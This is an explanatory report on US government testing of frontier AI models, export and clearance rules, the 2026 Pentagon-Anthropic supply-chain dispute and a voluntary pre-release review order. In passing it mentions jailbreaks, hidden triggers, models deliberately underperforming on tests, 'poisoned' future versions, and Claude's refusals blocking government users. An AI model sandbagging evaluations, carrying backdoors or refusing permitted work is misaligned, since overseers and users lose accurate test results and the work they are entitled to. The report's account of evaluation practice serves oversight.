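# Government access, security vetting and foreign participation in frontier AI development

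## What governments can ask of AI developers, and the terms used

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them. Since 2023 governments have wanted to test these models before their public release, decide which foreigners may use them or help build them, and vet the people who have access to them. American officials have mostly pursued these aims with tools that predate the industry: purchasing contracts, export licences, the clearance system for military secrets and, very often, requests for voluntary cooperation.

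A government can try to control the model, the company that makes it, or the people who work there. Testing and export controls apply to the model. Export controls can restrict who receives its files or the technology behind it. Reporting duties, contract terms and reviews of foreign ownership apply to the company. Visas, security clearances and background checks apply to individual workers. These categories overlap, since an export rule about source code also determines which engineers may open which files inside a company's offices.

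### The agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's model-testing unit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. SSTI, an American research-policy organisation, reported that when the Commerce Department renamed the unit, it also changed the unit's priorities. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government and would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It works by voluntary agreement and cannot compel a developer to hand anything over. By October 2026 the unit had been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same voluntary functions.

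It is unclear how independent the unit still is of the White House, and the evidence comes largely from unnamed officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials there. A November Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), described a request that staff report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If it has stopped publishing, outsiders can no longer check its test findings.

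The British government founded the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests advanced models and studies their risks. It is not a regulator, and it too relies on developers' consent to get access to a model before release.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs legally binding controls on "dual-use" exports, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The controls are set out in the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS alone decides whether an item falls under them. BIS normally issues public rules, but it can also write to a single company to say that specified exports now need a licence, which trade lawyers call an is-informed letter. Under the rules on foreign-made goods, a senior official may give this notice orally, provided a signed version follows within two working days.

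### Grades of access to a model

Saying that a government "tested" a model conveys little, because testers can have different levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the fullest public account of these levels, sorts them into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box testers see some of the model's internals or can retrain it on their own data. White-box testers see everything.

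The lowest level of access is ordinary querying, in which the tester types prompts and reads answers, much as a customer would. This can turn up obvious faults and some jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), but it does not measure danger well. If the model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester does not know whether it is capable of answering, and filters placed around the model make the result even harder to interpret.

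Developers can give testers a "helpful-only" model, one that never went through the training that teaches refusal, and can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. The tester then sees something closer to the model's full ability, which matters because safeguards sometimes fail after release. According to NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access. They point out that there are too many possible prompts for sampling to cover, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's abilities.

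Fine-tuning access goes further, letting testers train the model a little more on chosen examples and see what it can then do. Modest retraining may bring out abilities that no prompt did, so the test gives a better upper bound on what a determined misuser could extract, especially where customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download it. Testers with this level of access may also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives steadier estimates from fewer samples because testers don't have to infer those probabilities from repeated answers.

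The last form of access is to the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that are, in effect, the model. A tester with this direct access, called white-box access, can watch the model's internal activity as it answers, alter that activity, and look for a hidden trigger or for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming on the test. The developer doesn't have to give away a copy, because the tester can work on the premises or through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Even so, as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

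Developers are reluctant to grant the deepest grade of access because each step up exposes more. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, a helpful-only model would assist a malicious tester with a cyberattack, and the theft of weights cannot be undone. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards such as non-disclosure agreements, audit trails and temporary accounts can probably contain these risks, and that companies could provide grey-box access today. They base this more on practice in other inspected industries than on experience with frontier models. Government testing also raises a concern that they do not examine at length. NIST says that evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and some of those agencies might have their own uses for a model without safeguards.

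Deep access is of little use without time and background information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester can run existing tests in a week, but designing new ones or repeating those that failed usually takes longer.

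### Before internal use, or only before release

"Pre-deployment" testing usually means testing before customers get the model. But a developer's own staff may start using the model well before that, to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. This is called internal deployment, while releasing the model to outside users is called external deployment.

A company might finish training a model in January, start using it internally in February, invite a government tester in May and release it in June. The May test can still prevent customers from getting the model's help with a weapon. But it comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong from February on, such as theft of the weights, an employee's misuse of a version without safeguards, or flaws the model introduced into code the company now relies on. Testing in May is early enough for a tester worried only about public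 misuse, but one worried about theft, or about AI systems speeding up AI research unobserved, would want to start in January.

Results from early testing may not apply to the released product, because the model keeps changing. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved during training. Early testing is also difficult to require by law. Governments can observe sales and exports and attach conditions to them, but internal use is not visible outside the company unless someone has a duty to report it. NIST describes its agreements as enabling evaluation before models are "publicly available", which does not specify that evaluation must happen before internal use.

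### Deemed exports and foreign persons

Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. The release can happen through a conversation or by letting the person view a screen. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) note that deemed exports occur most often in employment.

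Suppose two Indian citizens work as engineers at an American firm, one on a work visa and the other with a green card (lawful permanent residence). Both ask to read the source code of a program on the government's control list, and sending that code to India would require a licence.

The firm first has to determine whether the code is subject to the regulations. Published software generally is not, and neither are the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A firm that decides to keep its results proprietary loses that exemption. This code is secret, so the regulations apply. There would also be a release, because letting someone inspect code on a screen or explaining it aloud is enough. Giving someone a password, knowing that this will lead to a release, needs the same permission as the release itself.

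Whether the firm needs a licence to show someone the code also depends on that person's status. The permanent resident is not legally a foreign person, so the firm may show him the code without a licence. The engineer on the visa is a foreign person, so showing her the code counts as an export to India. That export would need a licence, so she cannot see the code until the firm has one, unless an exception applies. If she had become a Canadian citizen after becoming an Indian one, the rule for Canada would apply instead, because the most recent citizenship or permanent residency governs. If she had asked only to run the compiled program, the deemed-export rule would not have applied, because it covers source code but not object code (the machine-readable form).

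Each licence application covers one person. It contains her passport, visa and work permit, a résumé with every gap explained, any military service, a precise account of what she will do with the code, and the firm's plan for keeping the code from others. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the firm accepts the licence conditions, which include a yearly report on her status. If she later gets a green card, the firm no longer needs the licence.

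In ordinary speech, a "foreign national" is anyone with another country's citizenship, which includes both engineers. The regulations treat the term as a synonym for "foreign person", which BIS defines to exclude US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* includes refugees and people granted asylum in the last group. The legal term therefore covers fewer individuals than the everyday one, though it also covers foreign companies and governments. An order against "foreign nationals" can affect very different numbers of people depending on which definition its drafters had in mind.

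All of this concerns people who receive code or know-how. It is harder to say whether remote use of a model, where a customer sends prompts and gets back text, counts as an export. That question is relevant to the June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models.

### Security clearances

A security clearance is a government decision that someone may see classified information. Neither people nor companies can apply for one on their own initiative. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires a private firm to have a sponsor and to need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The sponsor must be a government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The government then examines the company. Its senior manager, its security officer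 and the official in charge of insider threats must all obtain clearances. The examination includes a foreign-ownership review, which assesses whether a foreign interest could direct the company in ways that expose classified information or harm classified work.

The firm may put forward only employees who need access to classified information for their work on a classified contract or a bid for one. The government can process employees needed for a bid or contract negotiation at the same time as the firm, but they may not see classified information until the government has approved both them and the firm. Each employee fills in a long questionnaire about their life. Investigators check records and may hold interviews, and some agencies add a polygraph test. Approved employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and may see only the classified information their job requires.

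The rules forbid a firm from building up a "cache of cleared employees" for later use. The *Security Executive Agent Policy on Submittal of Applications*, a memorandum from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), makes a limited exception for managers who oversee classified contracts without working on any one of them. It limits them to two people or 2 percent of the clearances the contract requires, whichever is greater, which allows six managers on a contract with 300 cleared staff and two on a contract with 50. So an AI company without classified work has no ordinary way to have the government clear its researchers, even if it thinks that would be a sensible precaution.

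Non-citizens are normally ineligible for a US security clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces the rule to Executive Order 12968, which reserves eligibility for citizens. The exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which a foreigner can receive if a specific contract urgently needs their rare skills and no citizen who holds or could get a clearance is readily available. It does not cover Top Secret material or any intelligence or communications-security information. Under DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the Defense Department's vetting agency, the authorization applies to a single program or project and is cancelled when the work ends. It cannot be used in place of an export licence.

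A green card holder thus counts as an insider under the export rules but not under the clearance system.

| Worker in the United States | Controlled source code | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence needed | Eligible for a clearance, with a sponsor |
| Permanent resident, refugee or asylum holder | No licence needed | No clearance; limited authorization in rare cases |
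| Engineer on a work visa | Licence needed if an export to the home country would need one | No clearance; limited authorization in rare cases |

A company's own checks are separate from a government clearance and need no sponsor. An employer can take up references, search public records and monitor its network for unusual behaviour, but it has no access to the government's intelligence files, and employment-discrimination law limits how it may treat nationality. The company also decides who may access its model weights and training methods. These are ordinarily trade secrets, not classified information, so a clearance alone does not give access to them. Both systems apply when model testing is classified. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test those companies' models in classified environments. An employee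 without a clearance could not see classified results about their own company's model.

### From voluntary commitments to testing agreements, 2023 to early 2025

American policy began with voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to put their models through internal and external security testing before release, and to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them and did not specify who the external testers should be.

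President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made some reporting mandatory, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the government about the training, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The duty covered planned and ongoing training, so it applied well before public release and, at least on paper, before internal use. It did not give officials the right to test the model or the power to stop it.

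Two days later Britain opened the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should take part in testing models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this testing.

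The American institute got its access in August 2024, through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after public release. It then began joint work with Britain, and NIST lists a pre-deployment test by the two countries' institutes among its activities. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The testing agreements continued because they rested on the companies' consent. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

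## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The American government buys AI models as well as testing them, and as a customer it can set conditions. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over one such condition with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the penalties the government imposed.

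### From contract to blacklist

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the facts and sets out those neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The Pentagon's vetting agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar awards that summer.

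Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a human decision. On Claude Gov, these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

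In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

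The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court file linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an anonymous news site's account that quotes the later appeal ruling at length. The record does not show what the executive asked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude in the operation.

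Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal paperwork is dated 3 March.

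### What each side holds

The Pentagon argues that the president and the officials he appoints decide how to fight, within the limits the law already places on surveillance and the use of force. In its view, a supplier that adds its own limits gains an unelected veto over military operations. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, declared in court papers that the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also argued that a developer can alter each new version of a model in ways the customer may not detect. Using Claude therefore requires a trust in Anthropic that the Pentagon no longer had.

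Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but it objected that it knew the limits of its own product. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI can assemble information about Americans in ways existing law never anticipated, so restricting the Pentagon to lawful uses is a weak safeguard. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. In its view, a company may choose its terms of sale and a customer may buy elsewhere, but the government may not punish the company for refusing or for explaining its refusal in public.

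Neither side disputes that the Pentagon could have switched suppliers. The lawsuits are about what more it could do.

### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a defence bill that Congress took up in 2010, when it worried that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines the danger more broadly. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out that definition.

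| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the government may do | Exclude a supplier from work on national security systems | Bar a supplier from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
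| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court with jurisdiction |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require an official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law makes it a crime to sell or use the product. The designation closes off government business and affects other companies through their defence contracts.

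Suppose a contractor builds Claude into software that helps commanders plan air strikes, while its personnel office uses Claude to draft job advertisements. Hegseth's post would have ended both uses. Section 3252 could cover the planning software, because that goes into a national security system, but the section's rules exempt equipment a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Section 4713 covers subcontracted work for the agency more generally, but still wouldn't seem to cover job advertisements. The government conceded in court that no statute supported the wider ban.

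In practice, contractors may not make such a fine distinction. In early March, a Pentagon memorandum gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and required them to add the prohibition to all current and future contracts with defence suppliers. Trade associations told the California court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against these estimates.

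### The Defense Production Act as an alternative

President Biden based his 2023 reporting duty for AI developers on the Defense Production Act. The Act also lets a president require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities. In 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators.

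What the Act could require of an AI company depends on the government's order. An order to supply the existing Claude Gov before serving other customers would be the easiest to defend, since the company already sells that service. An order to supply the same model without the two restrictions would be harder to defend. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, and the government could answer that the policy is an attempt to control the customer. The regulations also allow the department to direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

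The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. The same regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. Anthropic could also object on free-speech grounds that the government was compelling it to write something.

According to the court record, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide service without the restrictions. Because the restrictions on Claude Gov were contractual, compliance might have required no engineering. It also would not have addressed Anthropic's claim that the model was unreliable for autonomous weapons. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court in this dispute had to decide how far the government's powers under the Act extend. Even a successful order would have fallen well short of the government takeovers of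 laboratories that some forecasters imagine.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because each statute has its own route to court, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March while the case proceeded. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Judge Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The file did not discuss any less intrusive measure. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. His four-page memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

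The government's reasons also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. But on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin thought both facts were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

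She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand, in violation of the Fifth. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

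Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this broader definition requires no bad motive. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a refusal can deny the Pentagon a function it needs. The lack of a remote off-switch did not help the company, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The D.C. Circuit added that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users more than once. The California record includes one such case in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

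Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it refers to deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

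Her warning is persuasive because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. An agency head could, on the majority's reading, treat almost any of them as a possible supply-chain risk, provided the findings on necessity and alternatives were also made. The majority was lenient on those findings too, accepting that Hegseth could make a clean break without examining each contractor's use of Claude. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objected to the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

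The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the wording differs, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Michael cited the refusal in his memorandum but also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports both findings. Hegseth's ultimatum favours the D.C. Circuit's, because he threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected the clause, which implies that accepting it would have ended the dispute. But the refusal alone does not easily explain the ban on all commerce with the company, or the language Hegseth used to announce it.

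On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. The request was apparently still pending then. Until a court changes the result, the Pentagon may use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling against the § 3252 designation and the government-wide ban still stands.

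### Purchasing power as a means of control

The government could have stopped buying from Anthropic without the designation. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, listed the ordinary options: end a contract for convenience, decline to renew it, tell the main contractor on a particular project not to use Anthropic, or seek to debar the company under the normal procedures. The designation added speed and reach, because it could turn the government's dispute with Anthropic into a problem for the company's other customers.

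Even so, the pressure did not get Anthropic to accept the clause the Pentagon wanted, though it may have worked better on other companies. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Much of the Pentagon's bargaining power comes from competition among suppliers, and that power shrinks when one supplier has something the others lack. The interest in Mythos suggests this had begun by April.

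Purchasing terms also govern only what the buyer does with the product. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the Pentagon could have used Claude more widely, but it would have gained no right to inspect the weights, test a model before its release or learn how the company used it internally. The dispute offers little evidence about how the government could influence a developer that sells nothing to the military, directly or through contractors, because that developer has no such contract to lose. The government would need legal powers that do not depend on a sale, such as the export controls it applied to two other Anthropic models in June 2026.

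## The 2026 executive order and voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before that export order, President Trump signed a milder measure, Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Much of the three-page text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer networks against AI-assisted hacking. One section covers the review of new models. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service interprets the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

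Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order in May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with anyone else. Companies argued that this would slow their product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Some companies wanted a 14-day limit. The signed order allows up to 30 days and adds the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies these as the two main changes.

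### Which models the order covers, and who decides

The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the order defines only by their skill at hacking, or "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of computing power, so a company could determine for itself whether it had crossed it. Under Trump's order, a classified benchmarking process sets the threshold, so a company has to ask whether it has crossed it. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

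The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three departments consult the National Cyber Director, who runs a White House office on cybersecurity, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting several of the same officials.

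The order also provides for "trusted partners", organisations that get a covered model before the general public. Both attackers and defenders can use a model that is good at finding software flaws. If a bank or power company gets the model a few weeks early, it can find and patch its own flaws before criminals can use the same model to look for them. A separate provision requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and patching flaws. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might need access to covered models.

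Under the order, developers are to "collaborate with the Federal Government" on selecting trusted partners, but it contains no selection criteria. It also does not specify whether an allied government's testers, such as Britain's, could qualify.

### From notice to release

Suppose a company is training a model that it hopes to sell in late May. The company may ask the government during development whether the model will count as covered, and it does so in February. The NSA runs its benchmarks. It has no deadline for answering, and officials have to share their assessment with the company only "as appropriate". In March the NSA's director designates the model as covered.

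The company plans to give the model to its first outside partners on 1 May, so it gives the government access 30 days earlier, on 1 April. Thirty days is the maximum, and the company could have offered ten. The company can attach conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order does not specify the testers' level of access, which could range from an ordinary account to a version without safeguards. During April, the company and the government also agree on the partners.

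The partners receive the model on 1 May. The order sets no length for this phase. If the company gives them three weeks, the public gets the model on 22 May, 51 days after the government did. Some news reports describe the window as 30 days before public release, but the order's 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, so the practical delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

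Suppose that in April the testers discover that the model can break into hospital networks unaided. Officials can tell the company and ask it to wait, but under this order the company may still release the model on 22 May. Section 3(c) rules out reading the review provisions as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* recalls that, before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The order gives nobody a power over models equivalent to the Food and Drug Administration's power to keep a drug off the market.

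The order also gives the company little protection. It creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit if its review overran. The order has no rule about internal use, so the company's engineers might work with the model for months before the government's testing window opens.

### OpenAI's June release

Officials used the trusted-partner idea within weeks, before they had finished designing the framework. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve each partner individually. This account comes from Gao Ya's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The article says OpenAI was forced to limit the release but identifies no legal order requiring it to.

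Government records from a later lawsuit are consistent with this account. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the Office of the National Cyber Director's list of 28 records that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. All but one are emails to AI developers. The earliest dates from 25 June, about three weeks after Trump signed the order and five weeks before the date on the finished framework. The summary does not name the developers, so only the timing connects the records to OpenAI.

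The records also give the best available evidence of how partners are selected. The cyber director's office explained that it draws them from confidential customer lists it receives. Developers apparently submit their customers' names, and officials decide which of them may get access first. A rural hospital that has never bought anything from OpenAI would have no obvious way onto such a list, although the order describes just that sort of organisation as needing help.

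### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. By early July they were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) and *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) said that in late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really decline.

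CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an unnamed White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go through it. Some details may still have been open, because according to 高's Yicai article, participants were discussing that day whether they needed another meeting to settle them.

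According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the government's list, the document is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July and is seven pages long. Two people who knew about the August meeting also said Trump's advisers had told the companies that the review would not, for now, cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The order itself does not exempt them.

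クラウド Watch's Japanese technology column *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) calls it strange to leave open-weight models out of the review, and on security grounds the criticism seems right. A check before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft argue that open models improve competition and help defenders, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers. These are reasons not to restrict open models, but they don't explain why the government shouldn't even test them.

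In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had withheld the framework, its test metrics and its starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, sued for the AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House science office responded first, with 132 almost completely blacked-out pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. The cyber director's office then refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump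 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the office said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages.

The office's reasons include national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential deliberations. Secrecy is easier to justify for the NSA's hacking tests than for every line of a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure, especially since officials had already gone through it with more than ten companies. The government identified only one record on the framework's legal basis, a draft executive order from 24 May, and withheld that as well. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

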